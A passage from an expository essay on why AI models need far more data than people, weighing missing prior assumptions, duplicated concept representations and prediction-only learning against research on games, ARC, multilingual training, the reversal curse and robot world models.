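- Objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect one another only by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
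- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

He argues that general AI systems should have these assumptions built in. He also mentions inborn assumptions about learning itself, which may include expecting information to come in modules arranged in a hierarchy. That is very close to assuming that the world has separable parts.

Inborn knowledge may explain how quickly a child learns to stack blocks, but Sutskever doubts that evolution helps people with mathematics and coding. Chollet himself says that evolution can pass on only a little information, and that people share most of this core knowledge with other primates. Other primates don't learn algebra, so something else must explain much of how efficiently people learn such subjects.

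Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play an unfamiliar game. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, collects a key and reaches a door. They then changed its appearance so that players could no longer rely on some of what they knew, but kept the underlying game the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, with no instructions about the goal.

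| Version of the game | Average time to finish | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
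| The same, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| All these visual cues masked | 20 minutes | 40 |

Hiding which things in the game were objects hurt players' performance more than hiding what the objects were, so assuming that the scene contains distinct things worth investigating helped more than knowing that keys open doors. Babies also acquire these kinds of knowledge in roughly the order of their importance in the game. They have a basic notion of objects at about two months and recognise particular objects quickly at 18 to 24 months.

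A reinforcement learning program played a simpler version of the game. Masking the identity of objects, their location or the places where one can walk made no significant difference to it, because it had no prior knowledge of these things. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because the design of its network contained the assumption that similar-looking things are similar.

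Visual knowledge seems to explain only part of the data gap. Masking all the visual cues in the larger game slowed people down 11-fold. In another simple game, the program needed about 4 million key presses and people about 3,000, a ratio of roughly 1,300. The games differ, so this comparison is only rough. People playing the masked game could also still use their knowledge of gravity and arrow keys, and the figure of 20 minutes may be too low because many people gave up before finishing.

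The experiment can't show that the knowledge was inborn. Nobody is born knowing about keys, and some of the players had presumably met ladders and spikes in other games. The experiment is relevant to grounding because it suggests that experience of the world teaches people what things are for, and that this knowledge lets them learn a new game quickly. Some of that knowledge can also be learned from text, so it doesn't necessarily have to come through the senses.

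Prior knowledge can also mislead. In a small game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards, people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving a program the assumptions

If missing assumptions cause the limitations, supplying them should help. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tried this with a program called EMPA. It assumes that a game consists of kinds of objects, that some of them are agents that chase or flee, that objects affect one another only on contact, and that objects of the same kind behave alike. It still has to learn the details, such as whether touching a red block destroys the player.

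With ten kinds of object, these assumptions still allow more than 3.6 × 10^37 different games. But 125 perfectly chosen yes-or-no observations would be enough to single out one of them, because each would halve the number that remain. EMPA looks for informative observations by planning ways to bring together objects that it hasn't yet seen touch. It also uses its current theory of the game to predict the results of its actions before it moves.

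Across 90 games, EMPA learned about as fast as people, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human level on 79 of them. People were more than 100 times as efficient as a standard deep reinforcement learning program on 67 games, and more than 1,000 times as efficient on 45. EMPA also carried its knowledge over to new levels with different layouts. The standard program learned four levels of a butterfly-catching game but failed the fifth because the obstacles had a slightly different shape.

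Here one set of assumptions helped with data efficiency, with new arrangements of familiar objects and with predicting what those objects would do. This is the best evidence for a cause common to all three limitations, but it has two weaknesses. First, Tsividis and colleagues gave EMPA a symbolic list of the objects and their positions, so it did not have to connect symbols to what was on the screen. Its assumptions improved its physical prediction, but the test could not show whether they would improve perception. Second, they wrote EMPA's theories in a version of the language used to write the games, so its assumptions fitted the games exactly. They accept that the approach may not work as well in a world that fits less closely.

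The assumptions were not sufficient by themselves either. Building in the assumption that the world contains objects didn't help much unless EMPA used it to decide what to do next. When the researchers replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with mostly random moves, it failed many games completely, and when they removed parts of its planning, it also failed some.

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) built in much weaker assumptions. It treated the grid of an ARC puzzle as a picture, whereas most programs read it as a string of symbols. Its network processed small patches of the grid along with their two-dimensional positions. It was trained on puzzles that had been moved around and enlarged, so that it learned to ignore position and size. Before attempting each new puzzle, it was also trained briefly on that puzzle's examples and on rotated, reflected and recoloured copies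 of them.

These changes raised its score on the first ARC test from 26.8% to 54.5%. The network had 18 million parameters and had trained only on ARC puzzles and extra examples generated from the same rules. A version with 66 million parameters scored slightly lower, at 53.0%, because it overfitted its training data. A combination of several networks reached 60.4%, about the same as the average person's 60.2%. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, had scored 15.8%.

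Assumptions about flat space helped the network, which had never seen a photograph. A programmer can supply such assumptions without giving the network any contact with the world, so the result doesn't show that grounding helped, although the paper's title suggests it did. It is good evidence that suitable assumptions can replace a great deal of data, but not that they are necessary, since a system built on the language model Grok-4 had already reached 79.6%. Hu and colleagues' best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 11.1%, far below the best scores of 2026.

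### Could a large model learn the assumptions?

The main objection is that a large model can learn these assumptions from its data, so nobody has to build them in. Brady and colleagues' own results support this. When they used networks pretrained on large image collections as their encoder's starting point, accuracy on new combinations rose, and larger-scale pretraining tended to raise it more. Standard networks can also learn to recombine when trained on sufficiently varied tasks. Tsividis and colleagues say that systems with less built-in structure might one day match EMPA.

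Brady and colleagues reply that pretraining does this less data-efficiently. A model can learn from pictures that animals and backgrounds are separate, and then recombine them, but it needs millions of pictures to do so. If they are right, the hypothesis survives in a modified form, in which missing assumptions explain why the first stage of training needs so much data, and recombination improves as the model acquires those assumptions.

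If this version is right, a model should learn each further skill from about as little data as a person needs once pretraining has supplied the assumptions. The evidence is mixed, because pretrained models learn quickly from a page of instructions but slowly when a skill takes practice. Missing assumptions can't easily explain both results, since the same model has the same assumptions in each case. Either the model can't use its assumptions when training changes its connections, or the slow learning has a different cause.

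## Second candidate cause: the same concept stored in separate copies

Pretrained models learn quickly from a page of instructions but slowly from practice, perhaps because training ties what they learn to the form in which it was presented. Suppose a model has read about a bridge in both English and Swahili, but only the English text says that it opened in 1932. If the model has one concept of the bridge, it can give the date in either language. If it has two unconnected copies of the concept, it stores the date only in the English copy and has to learn it again in Swahili. Storing one concept as several unconnected copies is called compartmentalisation.

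If two copies of a concept both give correct answers, they produce no error, so gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections, need not merge them. If copies usually stay separate, all three limitations could follow. The model would need separate data for each form of a concept, it wouldn't carry over what it learned about a part from one setting to another, and it might not connect the word "coconut" to what a coconut looks like. Such a model could have all the right assumptions about how the world is structured but apply each only in some places.

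### One language in eight vocabularies

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, created this problem on purpose. They encoded English web text in up to eight vocabularies with the same words but different token numbers. Each vocabulary got an equal share of the text. If "apple" was token 500 in the first vocabulary, it was token 16,884 in the second and 33,268 in the third. A network that picked up this correspondence could apply what it learned in one vocabulary to all the others.

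To measure sharing, they counted how many more training steps a network with several vocabularies needed to predict text as well as a network with one. A network with eight vocabularies would need no extra steps if it shared everything between them, and about eight times as many steps if it shared nothing, because each vocabulary gets only an eighth of the data. At one point in the training of a network with 42 million parameters, it needed five times as many.

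The slowdown grew with the number of vocabularies. Even after 131 billion tokens, networks with more vocabularies still predicted text less well at all six sizes, from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, apparently because the copies had to share the network's limited capacity. When Howe and Wingate filled a second vocabulary with random tokens instead of language, performance on English didn't suffer, presumably because random tokens have no structure to store.

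The networks could use a shared solution across vocabularies, but ordinary training from a random start didn't find it. When all the versions of "apple" began training with identical connections, the penalty disappeared. Howe and Wingate also took a network that had already learned one vocabulary and copied that vocabulary's connections to the others. The network recovered its original performance in no more than 2% of the original training steps.

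### Learning to translate without merging

Showing the networks the same passage in two vocabularies is an obvious remedy, but in most cases it didn't help them predict ordinary text, even though they soon learned to translate almost perfectly. A network can translate between two vocabularies and still store a separate copy of the same concept for each.

Howe and Wingate also tried rewarding the network for having similar internal activity whenever it read the same passage in different vocabularies. The table shows how well the two remedies worked in a network with about 15 million parameters.

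| Vocabularies | Parallel text | Rewarding similar internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Little or no benefit | No benefit |
| 4 | Little or no benefit | Recovered 26% of the lost performance |
| 6 | Benefit only with mostly parallel text and a strong penalty on large connections | Recovered 83% |
| 8 | Clear benefit, given enough parallel text | Recovered 84% |

The change is abrupt, and its direction is surprising, because the remedies worked best when there were the most copies to merge. One possible reason is that eight copies waste more space than two, so the network gains more by merging them, but Howe and Wingate have no definite explanation. In their largest network, parallel text helped with eight vocabularies only when it made up at least half of the training data. With two vocabularies, it made performance slightly worse.

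These results show that separate copies can make a network need more data, so the link to data efficiency is the best supported of the three. But this was a worst case, because real languages share names, numerals and borrowed words, which help a model connect texts about the same thing. The networks were also small and processed only 64 tokens at a time, and most results come from a single training run.

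Howe and Wingate found some signs of the same problem in more natural data. Networks with 87 to 620 million parameters, trained on English and Chinese, performed almost as if the languages had separate vocabularies. But training was short, especially for the larger networks, so the result is weak evidence about fully trained models.

In another test, a network learned facts about 15,000 invented people. It could recall 83.8% of the facts from biographies if it trained only on biographies, but 18.8% if it also trained on the same facts as questions and answers. Giving the two formats separate vocabularies raised the lower figure to 51.5%. Separate copies therefore worked better than formats that interfered with each other, though one shared copy would presumably have worked better still.

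For larger models, Howe and Wingate cite Goldman and colleagues. They found that when leading models answer without intermediate reasoning, they often can't recall a fact in one language if Wikipedia has it only in another. This shows that the fact is hard to recall in another language, but it doesn't show how the model stores it.

Separate copies for each language can explain only a small part of the data gap. If English makes up half of a model's data, a model that shared nothing between English and other languages would need at most twice as much data to learn English. To produce even the smallest earlier estimate of the gap, 58,000-fold, a model would have to split each concept into tens of thousands of equally common forms. The divisions would have to be much finer than those between languages, such as learning addition separately for each kind of object.

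### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that such fine divisions are common. The language model GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it had more than one procedure for adding. They call this organisation "fractured", because one concept is split into pieces, and "entangled", because things that should be independent affect each other.

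Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture by taking a pixel's position and giving its colour. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time. Visitors chose the ones they liked, and the program altered the networks behind them to make the next generation of pictures. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network of the same design, gave it random connections and trained it by gradient descent until it drew almost the same skull.

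The activity of every unit in both networks can be displayed as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and later units built on it to form features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves didn't match until the final layer, and the pictures from earlier layers were disorderly. Changing a single connection in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network only distorted the picture.

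This proves that correct outputs don't guarantee good internal organisation, but it is weak evidence about language models. A single skull gives a learner little reason to treat symmetry as a rule. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a well-organised network, but they didn't test this. People also guided the breeding, and symmetry appeared long before the skull did. GPT-4 doesn't make GPT-3's mistake with the chickens. It may have merged its ways of adding or have a separate correct one for every case, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

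Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether internal organisation affects later learning. Their simplest example is the function |x|, which makes every number positive. They built a network by hand to compute

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Multiplying the result by a slope changes both sides of the graph together. Training used only positive numbers and moved the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times. Afterwards, the network remained much more accurate on negative numbers than networks that had learned |x| by gradient descent.

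The bred skull network had the same advantage. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained it to open and close the mouth using only part of the picture, and the rest of the face stayed largely intact, while the face drawn by an ordinarily trained network gradually broke down. They also got part of the benefit without breeding, by rewarding internal symmetry during the first training of a network that drew a butterfly. That network later forgot 47% less.

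This may help explain why models learn slowly from practice, since a model that damages old knowledge whenever it learns something new has to relearn what it lost. But the advantage disappeared when the new task didn't fit the network's existing organisation, as when the network had to paint an X on one side of the skull. Lehman and Stanley didn't test language models, and their methods require someone to know the right organisation in advance.

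### The reversal curse

A model trained on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" may be unable to name Mary Stone's husband, a failure known as the reversal curse. It is a very simple failure of recombination, because the model only has to use a familiar relation in the other direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry note in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) that models use facts much more flexibly when the facts are in the prompt, so the difficulty seems to lie in how training stores them.

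Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the reversal curse to the binding problem, which is how a network combines information spread across many units into a whole. This is an old question about brains, and Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber took it up for artificial networks in 2020. Someone who sees a red circle and a blue square has to bind red to the circle and blue to the square. People also bind knowledge from different occasions. After reading about the host of the 2024 Olympics and the centre of the French Revolution, they connect both to Paris. Wang and Sun think language models are good at the first kind of binding but poor at the second.

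In one experiment, transformers were trained on invented facts. Some facts appeared in both directions, so that the transformers could learn the rule for reversing them, and others appeared in only one. When each individual was a single symbol, the transformers learned to reverse facts well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means that the right answer always came first. When each individual had a two-part name, accuracy was 0.0%.

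Wang and Sun propose two reasons. First, a network represents Tom Smith in its lower layers when it reads his name, and in its upper layers when it is about to produce his name, and training doesn't connect the two. Second, similar names interfere with each other. If a and b are the representations of Tom Smith and Tom Stone, a training step changes a by

−η × (|α|² × gₐ + (α·β) × g_b)

α and β are the patterns of activity that the two names produce, gₐ and g_b are the directions in which changing each representation would increase the error, and η is the step size. Suppose each name sets ten units to 1 and the rest to 0, and the two names share four of their active units. Then |α|² is 10 and α·β is 4, so Tom Smith's representation receives his own correction with a weight of 10 and Tom Stone's with a weight of 4.

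Wang and Sun changed the network to address both problems, which helped considerably. They trained it to predict an internal representation of the answer instead of the name, and then gave each name its own place in a memory layer. The improvement supports their explanation, but they had to give the network the location of each concept, and they accept that their solution is tailored to reversal.

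Researchers still disagree about what causes these reversal failures. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes them to predicting text from left to right, because models trained on facts in both orders largely stopped failing. Ma, Huang and colleagues show in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) that a left-to-right model doesn't always need the reversed facts. They added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no new information, to the training data and raised the success rate of a model with 1 billion parameters from near zero to 50%.

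Coda-Forno and colleagues found that training can fix the reversal curse without merging the copies. Training models to fill in hidden words raised their accuracy on reversed facts about fictional celebrities from near zero to as much as 86%, but only if the hidden words sometimes included the name the model would later have to produce. The models still appeared to store a fact and its reverse separately, although the researchers checked only for simple relationships between the two. The largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of the reversal curse remains in the leading models of 2026.

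Experiments support the link between separate copies and failures of recombination only in the special case of reversal. It is still conjecture that separate copies also cause the failures with unfamiliar pictures or long chains of functions.

### What languages share inside a model

The main evidence against compartmentalisation is that language models share concepts across languages. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B while it gave the opposites of words such as "big" in several languages. Tens of units responded to the word's concept or to the idea of an opposite, whatever the language, while hundreds responded to which language was being used. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found shared features in the middle layers of a small model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic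 and Chinese, so sharing doesn't depend on English being dominant.

However, the sharing is only partial. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. The models reused some of the same internal components across languages, mostly where the languages required the same grammatical operation. *Double Trouble* (2026) found that learning a second language changed how models represented English concepts more than retraining from different random starting weights did. This would be hard to explain if models stored each language's concepts completely separately, or if they stored each concept once, independently of language.

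These findings are compatible with Howe and Wingate's, because natural languages contain clues that Howe and Wingate's artificial vocabularies lacked. A model may also share a concept across languages without sharing every fact about it. "Big" and "small" are common in every language, while a fact about a village may appear in only one. Compartmentalisation is therefore probably mild for common concepts and more serious for rare facts.

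### Words and percepts

Compartmentalisation can't explain why a text-only model is weakly grounded, because such a model has no perceptions to store separately from its words. It could weaken grounding only in models that also take images or control robots.

Even for those models, the link to grounding is conjecture, and it is the least tested of the three links. Howe and Wingate used only text, and the skull networks handled no words. Wu and colleagues' networks learned to connect "book" in a description or photograph with "book" in speech, so training can connect a word to a percept. But Howe and Wingate's networks learned to translate while keeping separate copies, so a network that connects two forms of a concept may still be unable to use in one form what it learned in the other. The partial convergence of vision and language models doesn't rule this out either.

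A direct test would be to teach a model facts about invented animals, such as which one has a striped tail, through pictures alone and then ask about them in text. If the model needed far more pictures to answer in words than to pick out the right animal in a new picture, that would suggest it stores separate copies of the same concept. A word and a picture are also just two forms of a concept, and neither of Howe and Wingate's remedies worked with only two vocabularies.

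## Third candidate cause: learning by prediction, without action, planning or inner reward

The third candidate is a fault in how a network learns, whereas missing assumptions and separate copies are faults in what it has learned. In pretraining, a model only predicts recorded data, so it never acts to test its understanding of the world.

Suppose a model watches videos of people entering a room. Each person presses two switches at once, and a lamp comes on. The model can watch for a thousand hours without learning which switch works the lamp, because either answer fits the recordings. A child in the room could find out by pressing only one switch.

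This example shows why someone might blame all three limitations on learning by prediction. Pressing one switch alone tests generalisation, because it is a new combination of familiar parts. Predicting what the lamp will do tests physical grounding. The example also illustrates data efficiency, because a single press is more informative than a thousand hours of video. The hypothesis is that a system trained only to predict recordings learns what occurs together rather than what causes what, and that this weakens all three abilities.

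But recordings often include other people's experiments. If one person in the videos presses only the left switch, the model can learn as much from it as that person did. Repair manuals and laboratory reports contain many such experiments. The hypothesis is therefore most convincing for experiments that nobody has run or recorded.

Supporters of this explanation also disagree about what is missing. Some emphasise planning, some the freedom to act, and some an inner sense of what is going well. These could be several deficits instead of one.

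### LeCun's proposal

LeCun thinks machines should predict abstract states of the world instead of words or pixels, and then use those predictions to plan. To predict every pixel in a video of a windy street, a model has to guess the position of each leaf, which is nearly impossible and rarely useful. If it predicts an abstract description instead, it can ignore the leaves and track an approaching car. LeCun calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

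Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, tested the idea on robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video with parts of each clip hidden. The network had to predict an internal description of the hidden parts rather than the parts themselves. It could have succeeded by giving everything the same description. To help prevent this, they took the correct descriptions from a slowly changing copy of the network.

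They then froze that network and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the arm's movements. The second network learned to predict how a movement would change the description of the scene. The result is a world model, an internal model of how situations change and what effects actions have.

To use it, a person supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup in its new place. The program then works as follows:

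1. It proposes several hundred possible movements.
2. The world model predicts the result of each, and the program scores it by the distance |predicted state − goal state|.
3. The program keeps the best movements, proposes new ones similar to them, and repeats this about ten times.
4. The arm makes the first movement of the best plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

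Assran and colleagues compared this program with Octo, a controller that learns by copying demonstrations. Octo had trained on far more robot data. They tested both programs in two laboratories that did not appear in either program's robot-arm training videos, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory.

| Task | World model with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
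| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Most of the differences are too large to be luck, even with only twenty trials per figure. Predicting descriptions also worked better than predicting pictures. A planner built on Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for the planner that predicts descriptions, and it never picked up an object and placed it.

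The results are weaker as evidence of planning. For the last two tasks, Assran and colleagues supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, so people had already divided each task into steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

The whole system also needed a lot of data. Its million hours of video equal 250 years of waking life, by LeCun's estimate of how many hours a young child is awake. The 62-hour result shows that a system can learn to control an arm quickly after training on an enormous amount of video, much as a pretrained language model picks up a new notation.

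### More robots, and more structure

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) enlarged the second network to 8 billion parameters and trained it on 6,692 hours of data from 12 kinds of robot. They gave it only one picture, of the final goal. The table compares the enlarged network with two controllers that follow written instructions, including the π0.5 controller that often ignored a changed instruction in Xie and Alanwar's tests.

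| Task | RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | π0.5 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 67% | 5% | 22% |
| Lift an object | 50% | 0% | 12% |
| Pick up an object and place it | 27% | 53% | 40% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because some goals were set with a picture and others with a written instruction. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the two controllers did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in the controllers' robot training data. If so, this is the familiar difficulty with parts that rarely appear in training, and setting the goal with a picture avoids it.

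The 27% is a more serious problem for LeCun's proposal, because picking up an object and placing it is the task that most needs planning. Training a world model to predict further ahead helps. In a simulated kitchen, Zholus and colleagues put a large appliance between the arm and its target. When they trained models to feed their own predictions back in for only two steps, larger models were not reliably better, and one with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. When they trained models on ten steps, performance rose steadily with the amount of computation used in training. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters still tended to leave the arm stuck on the wrong side of the appliance.

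Built-in structure seems to matter as well. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) divides the scene into separate objects before predicting what will happen. It succeeded on 86.1% of attempts in a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for the newer V-JEPA 2.1. Part of the improvement came from a better predictor, which raised V-JEPA 2.1's success rate to 58.3% when the researchers swapped it in. Both systems learn by predicting abstract states, so that can't explain the difference between them. Slot-JEPA's assumption that the world contains objects is a likely source, and it belongs to the first candidate cause.

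LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company based on his view. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. In June, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (Observer, 2026) quoted him as calling better language models "kind of a slow way" to human-level AI. In July he argued that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In September he told a computer vision conference that predicting pixels is the wrong problem, according to *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, published by the Chinese technology site Leiphone. He does not expect his own approach to produce dramatic results next year.

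He is also working on a weakness of these systems: their world model stops learning when training ends. NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model he helped develop that adjusts itself while planning, for example when an object weighs less than expected.

### Practising in imagination

V-JEPA 2 uses its world model to choose each movement. A program can also use one to practise. In model-based reinforcement learning, the program repeats four steps:

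1. **Observe.** It plays for a while and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it got.
2. **Learn the dynamics.** It trains a world model to predict the next situation and the reward from the current situation and an action.
3. **Imagine.** It starts from a stored situation and tries out actions inside the world model.
4. **Update.** It adjusts its strategy to favour the actions that turned out well in imagination, then returns to the real game.

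An hour of real play can supply many hours of imagined practice. DreamerV3, a program by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learned more than 150 tasks this way, with the same settings for all of them. According to the LessWrong essay on data efficiency, it was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Finding them takes thousands of decisions with few rewards along the way. Training lasted 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at Minecraft's 20 steps a second.

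Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, then practised only inside that model, never playing the real game during training. It outperformed an earlier program that had used about 100 times as much data, though it found diamonds in only 0.7% of its hour-long attempts.

Dreamer 4 is some evidence against the view that a learner has to act for itself, because it learned what actions do from recordings of other people's actions. It needed to know which actions people had taken, but only for a small part of the recordings. When the researchers kept the record of key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, the world model predicted the effects of actions almost as well as it did with the full record.

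EfficientZero V2 (2024) also plans during play. At each decision it samples a few possible actions and spends most of its imagined tries on the promising ones. It also returns to old experience and learns from it again with its improved model. The Atari 100k test allows it about two hours of play on each of 26 games. The score for each game is

(program's score − random play's score) / (human score − random play's score)

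so 1 is human level. EfficientZero V2 has a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, but these averages conceal very uneven results.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

Asterix alone contributes a score of about 7, which offsets the program's very low scores on several other games. The program beats people on 15 of the 26 games. On nine games, people still beat every deep reinforcement learning program in the comparison. One of these is Frostbite, which Lake and colleagues chose in 2016 to illustrate the data gap.

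Most of the games it loses require exploring a maze or waiting a long time for a reward, while most of those it wins require quick reactions and reward the player often. A world model can help a program learn much more from a little experience, but it can't predict a reward that the program has never encountered. People do better on such games partly because of their prior knowledge. Model-based learning therefore removes one source of data inefficiency but doesn't supply the missing assumptions.

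Whether to leave imagined practice out of the count is also debatable. Byrnes points to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. If it had played only 100 real games and simulated the rest, he says, the 40 million would still be important for understanding how it learns. People can't make up the difference in the same way, because replaying a chess game mentally takes up most of their attention. Another reader suggested that people might run much faster simulations unconsciously, which Byrnes finds implausible. If Byrnes is right, a program that matches people after two hours of real play may still learn far less than they do from each hour of practice, real or imagined.

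### What a capable agent has to know

Two mathematical results support the idea that capable systems need world models. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt considered an agent that must make good decisions even after its surroundings change. Suppose it bets on whether the lamp is lit. Someone tapes down one switch, disconnects the other, or does either at random, and tells the agent what has changed. To keep betting well after any of these changes, the agent must know which switch controls the lamp. An observer could work out which switch it is from the agent's bets alone, by varying the probability of each change and noting when the agent changes its bet.

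Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that always makes the best decision must have learned the true causal model, and that one that makes nearly the best decision must have learned an approximation. Their main assumptions are demanding:

- The agent has to cope with a very wide range of changes, affecting every relevant part of its surroundings.
- It knows what has changed.
- No single decision is best in every case.
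- Its decision doesn't affect the thing it is deciding about, just as a bet doesn't affect the lamp.

The last assumption excludes most of what a robot does. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions change their surroundings. Suppose a robot can choose between two goals before it pushes a door ten times. It can press a green button and succeed if the door jams at most three times, or press a red button and succeed if the door jams more than three times. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely outcome. An observer can estimate how often the door jams by changing the number three and watching which button the robot presses.

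The proof applies this method to every action in every situation. The recovered model must be more accurate when the agent can handle goals with more steps. Making the goals four times as long roughly halves the largest possible error. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not contain a world model. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its surroundings, that the rules never change, and that the agent can reach every situation from every other.

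These results support only half of LeCun's argument. They show that a sufficiently capable agent has a world model, but they don't restrict how it got one. If a language model became capable enough by training on text, it would have to contain a world model too. The theorems also don't cover how much data an agent needs.

### Orbits without gravity

Good prediction can't replace the capability these theorems assume. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were very accurate. They then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on a planet. This should have been easy if the model had learned Newton's law of gravity, because the law gives the force from the masses and the distance.

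The network did badly. When Vafa and colleagues looked for the formula that best described its answers, they got a nonsensical formula instead of Newton's law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb for particular cases. Vafa also led the study of New York taxi journeys, which had a similar result.

This is strong evidence that a network can predict well without learning why things happen, but weaker evidence that letting it act would solve the problem. Astronomers can't push planets either, and Newton worked from recorded positions, although he also knew how things fall on Earth. The task didn't require Newton's law of gravity, since Kepler had described the orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. The network may have lacked a preference for one simple law over many separate rules, which would make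 this another case of a missing assumption.

### Choosing what to learn

Learners that act can also choose their own data, which is called active learning. Suppose someone has many identical ropes and wants to find the lightest weight, between 0 and 100 kilograms, that will snap one. She tries 50. If the rope holds she tries 75, and if it snaps she tries 25. Each test halves the remaining range, so after ten tests she knows the answer to within 0.1 kilograms. If the weights were chosen at random, she would need about 2,000 tests to be as precise.

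*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) accepts that an advantage of this kind could in theory explain the entire data gap, but argues that it probably doesn't, because children don't choose their data very well. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game largely at random. The essay includes a personal anecdote about spending weeks of childhood making Mario jump into the first pit to hear the sound effect.

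These are anecdotes, and a child may get something from the hundredth viewing that an adult can't see. Still, learning that resembled the rope tests would look very different. There is better evidence that choosing actions matters for a learner that already has good assumptions, since the game-playing program EMPA did much worse without its deliberate exploration. So active learning probably explains some of the gap, but it seems to depend on knowing what is worth testing.

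### Inner rewards

In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that poor generalisation is the most fundamental problem with current models. He compared them to a more extreme version of a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. In his example, another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career.

Part of the explanation may be a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps towards a solution and learn nothing until it submits an answer. With a value function, it could detect after 1,000 steps that an approach was hopeless, and learn not to try it again.

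Sutskever thinks that people have a very robust value function and that emotions set by evolution are part of it. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks and made terrible financial decisions. Likewise, a teenager learning to drive senses immediately how badly they are driving, without a teacher grading every turn.

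However, Sutskever also said that anything a model can do with a value function it can do without one, only more slowly. On that view, the lack of a value function could explain part of the data gap, but not why models generalise badly. He believes people use another learning principle that machines don't, but he declined to say what it is, so nobody else can assess it.

According to the LessWrong essay, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, another of Patel's guests, suggests that evolution encoded reward functions in the genome, such as hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for approval, which direct what a person learns over a lifetime. This would help answer the objection that inborn knowledge can't explain algebra, because curiosity works on any subject and a few drives would take up little room in the genome.

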